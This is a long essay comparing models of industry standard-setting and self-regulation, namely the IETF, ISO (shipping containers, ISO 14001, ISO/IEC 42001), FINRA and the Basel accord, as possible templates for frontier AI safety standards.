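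Browser makers then put pressure on websites that had not adopted HTTPS. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Google later announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would turn on its "Always Use Secure Connections" setting by default, according to a news summary on FeedBagel's *HTTPS Adoption doubled this year*. With that setting on, Chrome asks for the user's permission before their first visit to a public site without HTTPS. No law required website owners to adopt HTTPS, but people reach websites through browsers, and a shop whose customers see a warning risks losing sales. Card networks have similar power over merchants.

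ISRG reports that the share of encrypted page loads worldwide, measured in Firefox, rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since, while the United States has been near 95% for some time. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives a starting figure of 39%, so the organisation's own baseline is a little uncertain, but the rise is large on either figure. ISRG (2025) also reports that the number of websites it serves rose from 492 million to 762 million in one year. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives higher shares for encryption, at 98.60% of requests from human users and 87.80% of requests from bots. It explains that published figures disagree because some count websites, while others count page loads or requests.

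Free certificates and browser warnings overlapped, so it is not known how much each contributed to the growth of encryption. Aas says that Let's Encrypt cannot claim all the credit. The order probably mattered, though. If a browser had put warnings on every unencrypted page in 2014, its users would have seen them on most pages they opened, and would have learned to ignore them or changed browsers. Site owners could also fairly have complained about the cost of certificates. Free certificates removed that complaint, and as the encrypted share grew, warnings became rarer and more worrying to visitors.

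Routing has no such mild penalty. Users don't see the route a packet takes, so a carrier can't warn them and can only accept an announcement or drop it. It can drop the 2% that are invalid with tolerable disruption. If it also dropped the roughly 38% that nobody has signed, it would cut its own customers off from a large part of the internet. Carriers can therefore punish announcements that contradict a signature, but they can't yet punish a failure to sign, which browser makers managed to do on the web. Public lists put some pressure on carriers instead. The internet company Cloudflare runs a site called *Is BGP Safe Yet?* that lists which networks check routes.

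### Is the IETF a good model for safety standards?

Some of the IETF's habits would suit a safety body well. Drafts are easy to propose and open to everyone, objections need reasons, and one stubborn participant can't stop the work. Its engineers also wrote sound standards for routing security and automatic certificates, and these cases suggest that the IETF is good at writing standards. But it has no inspectors or penalties, and Salz and Bradner describe the internet as resting on voluntary adherence to open standards. The pressure to follow the standards came from outside the IETF. A defence department threatened to cut off its contractors, browser makers warned visitors away from unencrypted sites, and large carriers stopped carrying invalid routes.

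Running code is also a weaker test for safety than for connection. In 1986 representatives of 65 vendors came to the first TCP/IP workshop in Monterey, California, and were disappointed to learn that nobody would certify their products. TCP/IP still spread, presumably because customers could see whether a product connected. But a broken routing filter looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to hijack a route. Two implementations that work together may also share the same vulnerability, so a safety standard needs tests that provoke failures on purpose.

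The procedure has no deadline either. Salz and Bradner say that it gives up guaranteed speed to get more genuine agreement. This tradeoff is reasonable when people can use an older protocol in the meantime, but less so when the lack of a standard is getting people hurt.

Nottingham and Resnick (2026) argue in *Making Decisions in the IETF*, a draft that would spell out current practice, that the IETF owes its legitimacy to the expertise of its participants and the success of its output, and not to representing anyone. That seems right for a message format, since the people who will build it know best whether it works. But a safety standard mostly protects people who take no part in writing it, and some of its hardest questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, are not technical. The draft also lets a chair give weight to whether companies want to implement a proposal. This makes sense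 for a protocol whose purpose is connection, because a format that nobody builds is useless. But a safety standard often has to ask firms to build something they don't want to build, and a chair who applied that test could reject it because of their reluctance, even though that reluctance is why the standard was needed.

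## ISO: how an international committee starts work and what certification adds

Anyone can propose a standard to the IETF, but ISO works through its members, which are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. ISO's attempt to standardise computer networks with OSI went badly, but firms worldwide use its other standards, from screw threads to quality management. Many members may want a standard that none is willing to write. ISO's procedure addresses this problem, which the IETF mostly leaves to chance.

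### From proposal to publication

The current rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), covers both ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. Within an existing committee, a proposal for new work can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the board that manages technical work, the chief executive, or an international association with the required formal tie to the committee. A company must persuade one of these to propose its idea. The proposer must supply a first draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader.

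| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two thirds of those voting, plus experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on each draft for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
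| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same majorities |

A text that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes can skip the approval stage and go straight to publication.

The proposal stage has a second condition because members can vote for a standard without committing to work on it. At least four participating members must nominate experts, or five if the committee has more than 16 participating members. If 30 countries vote for a new standard and none votes against, but only four offer experts, the proposal fails. The proposer can then ask for a further four-week ballot to find a fifth country, and if none comes forward the work doesn't start. The board can make an exception when only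 a few countries have the necessary knowledge.

This is a volunteer's dilemma that needs five volunteers instead of one, and each of the 30 supporters can still hope that others will send their engineers. But within a few months the ballot shows that everyone is waiting and who has offered nothing. The project still depends on volunteers after the vote. Convenors have to report experts who never contribute, and ISO can remove those experts. If the group then has experts from too few countries, the secretariat calls for more. If that call fails, the convenor and the secretariat decide whether the project can go on.

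Consensus at ISO means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on important matters from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition, and they must try to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. This is close to the IETF's rough consensus, except that at ISO countries vote afterwards, and slightly more than a quarter of them can stop a text that the chair thought settled.

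Experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* said a standard usually takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. ISO automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year and laboratory testing doesn't count towards the limit. This deadline is firmer than most committees have, but missing it results in no standard at all, so it puts no pressure on a participant who never wanted one. If a committee thinks a technology is still too immature for a standard, it can officially delay by opening a preliminary project, which has no target dates but lapses after 24 months unless it becomes a formal proposal.

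### The shipping container

ISO's best-known success is standardizing shipping containers, which companies had good reasons to keep different. Pan-Atlantic, later renamed Sea-Land, started the first modern container service in 1956 with 33-foot containers. Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot containers. According to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018), the New York Central Railroad wanted its own containers so that customers could not send their freight by the rival Pennsylvania Railroad. Containers also had different crane fittings, so one that reached the wrong port might have to stay on the ship.

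The US government had a military reason to want a single design. Levinson (2017), in *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, writes that the Navy feared having to supply troops overseas using incompatible ships and containers, and that domestic transport companies began talks in 1958 at the Navy's request. The US Maritime Administration, which supported merchant shipping with public money, took up the problem that year. It commissioned the *Survey and analysis of cargo containers for cargo ships* (Maritime Administration, 1958), which covered the United States and western Europe. The Federal Maritime Board's *Annual Report 1959* (1959) lists a contract, under the shipping subsidy law, to convert two cargo ships to carry containers for Grace Line, a private operator.

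Industry had also started to organise. In ISO's *Friendship among equals*, Vince Grey of the American Standards Association (now ANSI) recalls that two men, one of them a retired engineer from an aluminium company, telephoned him in 1956 about standard containers. Their efforts led to a committee of 75 trade associations and technical societies.

The committee easily agreed on a width and height of eight feet. For the length, members proposed pairs in which two short boxes fitted the space of a long one: 12 and 24 feet to suit Matson, 17 and 35 to suit Sea-Land, and 20 and 40. Egyedi explains in *The Standardized Container* that road law strongly influenced the choice. Thirty-five feet was the longest trailer length that every state allowed, but the committee dropped it when several states raised their limits to 40 feet in 1959. In 1961 the committee chose 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet.

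That left out Sea-Land and Matson, the two companies that ran large container services. They carried 70% of American container traffic in 1965, and neither accepted the result. They wanted to remain eligible for government orders, and Congress changed the shipping law so that the standard sizes got no preference. The government had helped start the search for a standard, but with this change it gave up the obvious means of making the two largest firms adopt it.

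ISO's committee on containers, TC 104, first met in 1961, after a proposal from the United States. It also needed volunteers to run the secretariats of its four subcommittees. The head of the British delegation argued successfully for BSI to take three of them, but just before the last day he had to say that BSI could afford only one.

The committee ended an argument over American aluminium and European steel by specifying what a container had to withstand and leaving the material open. Width was harder to settle, because most of the continental Europeans wanted 2,500 millimetres instead of eight feet, to gain 62 millimetres of space. The United States, Britain and Japan would accept that only if the maximum length fell to 30 feet. The Europeans cared more about keeping the 40-foot box, so they accepted eight feet. The committee also let the European railways and the Soviet Union put forward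 their own smaller containers as separate series, which Grey thought was a tactful way to let them fail. Buyers ignored both series, and the committee later dropped them.

The corner fittings, which cranes use to lift a container and ships use to secure it, raised both patent and safety questions. Keith Tantlinger had designed a fitting and matching lock for Sea-Land in 1955, and Sea-Land held the patent. A rival design from the National Castings Company had been little used and cost too much. Tantlinger, who by then worked for a trailer manufacturer and chaired the group responsible for fittings, called the process a dog fight. He asked Sea-Land to release the patent, and it did so in a letter of 29 January 1963, although the committee had already refused its 35-foot container length. Levinson writes that the release followed a decade of fruitless bargaining, which is hard to reconcile with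 the letter's date. Even after the release, according to Egyedi, the American negotiators turned down a modified version of the Sea-Land fitting, and the United States had no national standard to present when ISO's committee met in Hamburg in 1964. Tantlinger described the design to the delegates anyway and handed out half-scale models. Sea-Land later had to convert some of its ships to take the standard boxes, according to Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box*.

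While the committee met in The Hague in 1965, engineers in Detroit tested the American fitting under the loads that members had agreed a container must survive anywhere in the world, and reported that it was too weak. American railway wagons had cushioned couplers, but many foreign ones did not. Muller (1967) reports in *The Impact of Container Standards on Integrated Transportation* that the American standard assumed a shock of 1.5 times the force of gravity along the length of the container, while the ISO figure was 2.5. The US fitting also fell short when a crane lifted a fully loaded 40-foot box by its bottom corners at an angle. A small group that included senior executives of major companies drew up a stronger version. Buyers were soon asking for it in their orders, before ISO had finished its work on it.

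ANSI (2011) dates ISO's approval of the fitting to June 1967, when the committee met in Moscow. Grey says that until then, people feared spending a lot of money on the wrong containers. Afterwards, a buyer could order an ISO container, and the industry grew rapidly. By 1990, only 1.6% of the world's five million container units differed from the ISO heights and lengths.

The shipping lines had been waiting mainly because of a dispute over whose box would become the standard, and because nobody wanted to invest before it was settled. A public convenor started the talks, and a private firm gave away the patent that was blocking agreement. After that, no one had to enforce the dimensions, since a box of the wrong size earned less. The strength of the fittings was a safety matter, and for that the committee first agreed on the loads and then had the fittings tested under them, rather than relying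 on the market or on the word of the country that had designed them.

Success also made the standard very hard to change. European shippers increasingly used pallets that were slightly too wide to fit two abreast in an eight-foot-wide container. In the 1980s Grey, by then the committee's chairman, proposed a wider box. Shipping lines objected to the investment, and European and developing countries cited their road laws. A later proposal for a 49-foot container reached a committee draft, but an international survey then found the gains too small to justify replacing so much equipment.

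### ISO 14001: a certificate for procedures

Environmental management was a different kind of task for ISO, because a factory's waste doesn't have to be compatible with other companies' equipment. BSI published an environmental management standard, BS 7750, in 1992, the year of the Rio Earth Summit. ISO had set up an advisory group on the environment ahead of the summit. It formed a committee in 1993 and published ISO 14001 in 1996. Exporters had a reason to support an international standard, since without one they might have had to satisfy a different scheme in each market.

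An organisation that adopts ISO 14001 has to write an environmental policy, work out how its activities affect the environment, identify the laws that apply to it, set objectives, train its staff, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. It must also commit to obeying the law and to improving. The standard sets no limit on emissions, so two paper mills can both hold the certificate while one discharges ten times as much as the other, provided each has a working system for managing its discharges. Leaving out limits made agreement possible among countries with very different laws and levels of wealth, and it lets one text serve a bank as well as a refinery. It also means that people living near a mill can learn little about the state of the river from the mill's certificate.

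Procedures can still improve results. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared more than 3,700 US facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001 complied better with government regulation afterwards. Well-run plants may be more likely to seek a certificate in the first place. Potoski and Prakash modelled the decision to join to correct for this, but such a correction depends on assumptions that random assignment does not need. They suggest that the certificate works because it brings a good reputation, which gives firms a reason to spend money they would otherwise have saved. However, US regulators could inspect and fine these plants whether or not they held a certificate.

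In a later study, *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities that had built the standard into their daily work performed better environmentally than those that had adopted it superficially. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell the two kinds of facility apart and has to rely heavily on the auditor.

### Who pays the auditor

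ISO leaves certification to separate companies, and the firm that wants the certificate normally chooses one and pays it. An auditor who is too strict may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Most evidence on how much this matters is indirect, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested it on legally required pollution audits.

Gujarat obliged highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit by an outside auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half the plants under the old system. For the other 233, over two years, they made these changes:

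1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate fixed in advance.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates from their chimneys. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as they would if auditors were making them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence can't be the main explanation for the false readings.

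The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The owners of those plants presumably expected Gujarat's regulator, which could close a plant, to act on an accurate report.

The experiment introduced the reforms together, so it can't show how much of the change came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits. Copying only the cheapest reform would therefore be a mistake. The experiment also concerned quantities that a second technician can measure again a few weeks later. An ISO 14001 auditor mostly judges whether a system exists and whether people use it, and nobody can check that judgement with an instrument. If auditors misreported readings in Gujarat, where anyone with the right equipment could check them, there is little reason to expect more honesty where the question is vaguer. The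 same problem arises with auditors whom AI companies hire.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and frontier AI

ISO and the IEC have applied the ISO 14001 model to artificial intelligence. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as a management standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. An AI developer that wants a certificate has to adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, and assess both the risks of its systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. It then has to review a list of 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns, and justify any it leaves out. It also has to carry out internal audits and management reviews, as under ISO 14001.

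Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. To satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, it needs a process for assessing that risk, criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and records showing that it followed the process. The developer chooses the criteria. The standard doesn't include a test for dangerous knowledge of biology, set a level of capability at which training must stop, or specify how strong the safeguards must be. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit even if one released a model that the other would have held back.

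Certification still has some value, because a company that must name the person responsible for a risk is less likely to assume that some committee has dealt with it. Certificates for AI management have begun to spread, and Roberts and Ziosi cite the AI developer Anthropic and the IT company Infosys among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001. But the 50 experts they interviewed described uptake of international AI standards in general as low. In many industries a few big buyers can insist that suppliers get certified. The experts doubted that this would happen with advanced AI, because a few developers sell general-purpose models to customers in every sector and no single group of buyers has much power over them. SC 42 has tried to make certificates more reliable with ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It covers auditors' competence, but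 the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42, and one interviewee called it the most diverse standards process they had worked in. But it lacks some of the people who know frontier models best. Interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. A newcomer might need 18 months to become comfortable with the procedure, and these companies can sell their products without a standard because AI models don't have to connect with one another as networks do. Some established technology companies were very active and placed experts on several national committees at once, which matters because each country has one vote. Civil society groups struggled to spare a few hours a week. Efforts to bring in more people also had a drawback, because new arrivals reopened questions that the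 group had almost settled.

The interviews dealt mainly with bias in language models, on which countries disagree about values as well as methods, so they may exaggerate how hard it is to agree on other tests, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Slowness is a problem for both kinds of test. A project that SC 42 had approved in December 2023, when ISO/IEC 42001 came out, would have reached ISO's 36-month limit in December 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how AI moved over those years beyond generating information towards carrying out tasks with tools. It also assesses how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluating AI systems and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30%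 had reasonably stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses, which can be done without agreeing on pass marks. European standards bodies have adopted some of SC 42's work for the EU's AI Act but found other parts inadequate for that purpose.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO should leave frontier AI to faster organisations. ISO and the IEC would write standards for management and for problems that people already understand, while industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed tests. This division makes sense in terms of expertise, but each group would depend on the other's work. If a management standard requires a developer to test its models adequately, someone must define an adequate test, and certifiers won't check for a consortium's test unless a standard refers to it. MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, has a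 formal liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees. The safety institutes were already developing ways to evaluate models, but their links with the standards bodies appeared weak.

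## Stockbrokers: industry rules under a public supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, who are US stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. A stockbroker that ignores FINRA's rules can lose its business, whereas a firm that ignores an ISO standard loses at most a certificate. The change from a trade association to a body with real power over brokers took 27 years, a depression and two federal laws. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used FINRA as the model for the AI standards body he proposed in July 2026, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

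### Why the brokers wanted a law

Investment houses across the United States formed the Investment Bankers Association of America in 1912, with the stated aims of raising standards and protecting investors. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the association had no enforcement power, and many members preferred it that way.

The crash of 1929 and the Depression changed some of their minds. Congress created the SEC in 1934 and gave it authority over the stock exchanges, which already had their own rules and could expel members. But many securities changed hands "over the counter", meaning that dealers traded directly with customers and one another. Most of these dealers were small, and they had no common institution that could expel them.

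The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let each industry write a code of fair competition and gave the code legal force. Investment bankers drafted theirs with government officials. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation* reports that about 2,200 over-the-counter dealers approved it and 44 objected. By August 1934 the code committee had 2,754 members in 17 districts, and it later developed examinations for salesmen. Dealers had been losing business to unscrupulous newcomers who offered secret rebates, and a dealer who gave up such practices alone would have lost more. The lopsided vote fits an assurance problem. It also fits a wish to limit price competition, since the code's regional officials spent some of their time stopping dealers from offering discounts.

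In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the Act, and the code lost its legal force. Some industries were pleased, but the dealers kept a skeleton organisation going and asked the SEC for help. Administration officials wanted the SEC to enforce the old code itself, but the SEC preferred an independent industry body, and in September 1935 the two sides agreed to set up an interim committee. By October 1937 they had agreed on a set of rules but still had no legal means of enforcing them.

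The SEC needed the dealers as well. In June 1938 one of its assistant directors wrote that the commission "does not possess detailed information" about trade practices in the over-the-counter market. The dealers used this need in bargaining over a bill that Senator Francis Maloney had introduced that January and the SEC had largely drafted. They pressed for softer wording, such as "willfully violated" in place of "violated". Earlier, the SEC had considered making each firm choose between trading for customers and trading on its own account, because doing both created a conflict of interest. It settled for making firms tell customers which they were doing.

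The Maloney Act, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, allowed dealers to form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. Small firms feared that "large Eastern houses" would run any national association and considered forming regional ones. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, advised the organisers to build from the bottom up, and the commission insisted on new elections after registration. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered on 7 August 1939, and 2,616 firms had joined by the end of the year.

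Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act let the association forbid its members to give non-member dealers better terms than they gave the public. A dealer who stayed out therefore lost the trade discounts that other dealers relied on. By 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered firms belonged, and in 1983 Congress made membership compulsory. The Act's framers had expected several associations, but no rival to the NASD for general securities business ever registered. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

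The industry led in one sense, because it drafted the code, kept its organisation alive after 1935 and helped to write the law that bound it, but it was a statute that ended the wait. In 21 years without legal backing, the investment bankers produced a trade group. Within about 18 months of getting that backing, they had registered thousands of dealers and begun to discipline them. The law may not explain all of the difference, because the Depression had also frightened the industry, and the SEC might have imposed its own rules if the dealers had done nothing. Joseph Kennedy, the SEC's first chairman, told them that it was in everyone's interest for as much discipline as possible to be "self-imposed".

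### What FINRA can do that a club cannot

| Power | How it works | What a purely private body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The association must satisfy the SEC that it can enforce the securities laws and its own rules, with fair procedures | Set itself up, without official standing |
| Rules | FINRA files proposed rules with the SEC; once approved, they have the force of law | Write rules that bind only those who agree |
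| Fees | Member firms pay for their own regulator | Charge fees, but members can leave |
| Examinations | FINRA inspects firms and investigates complaints | Inspect firms that consent |
| Fines and expulsion | A firm that FINRA expels cannot carry on as a broker | Expel a member, which then carries on trading |
| SEC intervention | The SEC can review penalties, change rules and punish FINRA itself | Nothing comparable |

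According to Lawfare, this arrangement differs from voluntary self-regulation in having statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Because membership is mandatory, expulsion shuts a firm out of the business, so firms need a government supervisor they can appeal to.

The case of Eric Smith shows the sequence from inspection to penalty. Smith owned most of a company whose subsidiary was a registered broker, but he never registered himself, believing that this kept him out of FINRA's reach. According to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026), it went as follows:

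1. Between 2010 and 2015 Smith managed three bond offerings. The documents for the last of them contained false or misleading statements, and four investors put in $130,000.
2. A routine FINRA examination and complaints from investors brought the matter to light.
3. FINRA charged him under federal securities law as well as its own rules, ordered him to repay the $130,000, and barred him from working with any member firm.
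4. The SEC reviewed the penalties and upheld them.
5. Smith appealed to a federal court, which ruled in 2026 that FINRA had authority over him because he controlled a member firm.

A voluntary association could have done little to a man who had never joined it. Most FINRA cases are less dramatic. In July 2026 the online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle claims that it had not properly reviewed how well it carried out customers' orders, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. FINRA's fines totaled $95.1 million in 2015.

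The SEC's share of the work has grown. Douglas wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned", and hoped never to use it. In 1975, after gaps appeared in the industry's self-policing, Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change the rules of self-regulatory organisations and to review their penalties. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the SEC has moved from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room. Closer supervision needn't make rule-making very slow. When the NASD filed a set of trading rules on 18 November 1996, the SEC (1997) approved part of it on 10 January, less than eight weeks later. But the SEC had asked for those rules because of a scandal that the NASD had failed to stop.

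### The missing eighths

The NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic stock market that it both owned and policed, in 1971. Dealers on Nasdaq, called market makers, each post a price at which they will buy a share and a higher price at which they will sell it. Small customers usually trade at the best posted prices, so the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, called the inside spread, is a cost to them and income to the dealers.

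In the early 1990s most Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Suppose the most any dealer would pay for a share was $20 and the least any dealer would sell it for was $20¼. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them straight away would lose $250. If any dealer offered to sell at $20⅛, the loss would fall to $125. The average stock had eleven dealers, known as market makers, so it was reasonable to expect one of them to make that offer sooner or later.

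Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded stocks and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞) for 70 of them, including Apple. That kept the spread on these stocks at 25 cents or more. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

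Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to quote prices in odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, though the cost of dealing in them can hardly have fallen that much overnight. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had made the change together.

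Not all economists accepted that this was collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a dealer they have chosen in advance, who then matches the best displayed price. A dealer gains little by offering a better price if the orders go elsewhere anyway, so spreads can stay wide without collusion.

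The SEC had better evidence than price data, because its staff took testimony from traders and went through thousands of hours of recorded calls. Its August 1996 report described a convention, well known to traders, that a dealer whose own buying and selling prices were 75 cents or more apart should quote only in quarters of a dollar. Quotes for more than 3,200 stocks, over 80% of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier, followed the pattern. Senior traders taught the convention to juniors. Dealers who broke it got harassing telephone calls, and others sometimes refused to trade with them. One trader recalled giving in as a junior because he "wanted to be accepted".

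The SEC also found that the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public did not see. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, because a better price on Instinet did not lower what dealers could charge the public, so even a dealer acting alone had reason to behave differently there. But preference trading doesn't explain the telephone calls. According to the Federal Register, the Justice Department sued a group of dealers in July 1996, alleging that the convention amounted to an agreement to fix prices. The department found no sign that the dealers had ever all met and expressly agreed to it.

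By 1990 the NASD knew of facts that pointed to the convention, but it did not properly investigate them. Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board. Committees made up mostly of members decided whom to charge, judged the cases and chose which firms to admit. A separate committee, dominated by market makers, shaped the trading rules. The SEC found that the NASD was lax in enforcing rules that protected customers by requiring dealers to honour their posted prices and report trades on time.

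Yet the dealers had shown that they could discipline one another. The odd-eighths convention was precise, and nearly all of them followed it without having to wait for a regulator or a committee. It raised the income of the firms that enforced it, as the ban on discounts had under the 1934 code. An industry's ability to discipline its members is therefore poor evidence that it will do so on behalf of outsiders.

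The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD gave its board a majority from outside the industry, put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries, and committed to spending $100 million over five years on better surveillance and more staff. From January 1997, new rules also added dealers' prices on systems such as Instinet to Nasdaq's public display (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003).

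The SEC was right to accept part of the blame, since a 1963 study by its own staff had already described dealers in this market failing to honour their prices, blackballing rivals, and setting wide spreads by committee. Two finance professors with price data, and the newspapers that reported their work, achieved in a few days what the NASD and the SEC had not managed in years.

### FINRA in court

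The current debate is more about whether a private body may have such power at all than about whether FINRA is too lenient. FINRA's opponents argue that if it is private, Congress has given it too much government authority, and that if it is part of the government, the Constitution requires public officials to appoint the hearing officers who judge its cases. FINRA currently appoints those officers itself.

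Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track procedure, has had the most success with this argument. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held only that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, and FINRA proposed a rule that would delay expulsions until the SEC had reviewed them, according to Shumaker's *The Supreme Court Declines to Address Challenges to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*. Alpine's wider claims returned to the lower court.

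In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC must go before a jury if it wants civil penalties for fraud, and Smith argued that the same rule should apply to FINRA. He lost in March 2026 because he had not raised the point with the SEC first, but the majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. The court amended its opinion in June without changing the result. Later that month the investor Mark Cuban and several legal groups backed Smith's request for a rehearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026). The Legal Intelligencer's *The Impact of 'Jarkesy'* (2026), published at the end of August, concludes that a broker who raises the objection in time has a good chance of winning.

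A lawsuit may soon test that. In April 2026 two member firms, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, sued FINRA in Delaware, raising all the main constitutional arguments at once. They allege that FINRA, before filing its charges, told Nasdaq not to approve share offerings that Boustead was underwriting, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm that defends clients in such cases, so its account leans towards the critics. So far, though, the courts have restricted only FINRA's power to expel firms immediately and left its other powers in place.

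In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), FINRA defends itself as a private corporation carrying on a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation. Eric Murphy, one of the judges in Smith's case, pointed out that this defence is weak because brokers chose whether to join for most of that history, but since 1983 they have had to join or leave the business. Compulsory membership stops careless firms from opting out, but it is also the feature that makes FINRA look most like a branch of government.

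The SEC offered a more practical defence of self-regulation even while it was censuring the NASD. It argued that people in the industry know its tricks, can respond quickly, and can hold firms to ethical standards above the legal minimum, so the government needs fewer staff. The Cato Institute sees a drawback in making this arrangement constitutionally safe, since each new layer of SEC approval and appeal brings back the delay that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Delaying an expulsion until the SEC has reviewed it seems tolerable, because a wrongful one could destroy a firm, but a jury trial for every fraud case would be a much heavier burden.

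Graham Steele draws a different conclusion from the history of finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations can be part of a system of regulation but never all of it, and warns against rules that lock in the advantages of a few established firms. The odd-eighths affair supports his view that outside control is needed, since the NASD reformed only under pressure from the SEC, the Justice Department and private lawsuits. It is less reassuring about the public supervisor, because the SEC had already had the 1963 study for three decades.

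## Banks and card networks: a convenor, a gatekeeper and a pact between two countries

The SEC could back the stockbrokers' rules because it had authority over every broker in the United States. Large banks work across borders, and often no single regulator has authority over all the firms a standard would need to cover. Regulators can then end up waiting for one another, as firms do.

### Bank capital and the Basel accord

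A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners stand to lose. If a bank has made $100 of loans and borrowed $95 of that from depositors and others, it can lose $5 on the loans and still repay everyone. Requiring more capital makes a bank safer, but it also limits how much the bank can lend and, bankers argue, makes its loans more expensive. So a regulator who requires $8 of capital for every $100 of loans may send business abroad if another country accepts $3.

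Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, traces a steady decline in American banks' capital from the 1960s. The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 then raised doubts about whether the banks that had lent to the region were solvent. In 1983 Congress demanded a review of capital requirements for large American banks. Congress also feared putting these banks at a disadvantage, so it asked regulators to press for similar rules abroad. Japanese banks were an obvious worry because they traditionally held much less capital and controlled about an eighth of American bank assets.

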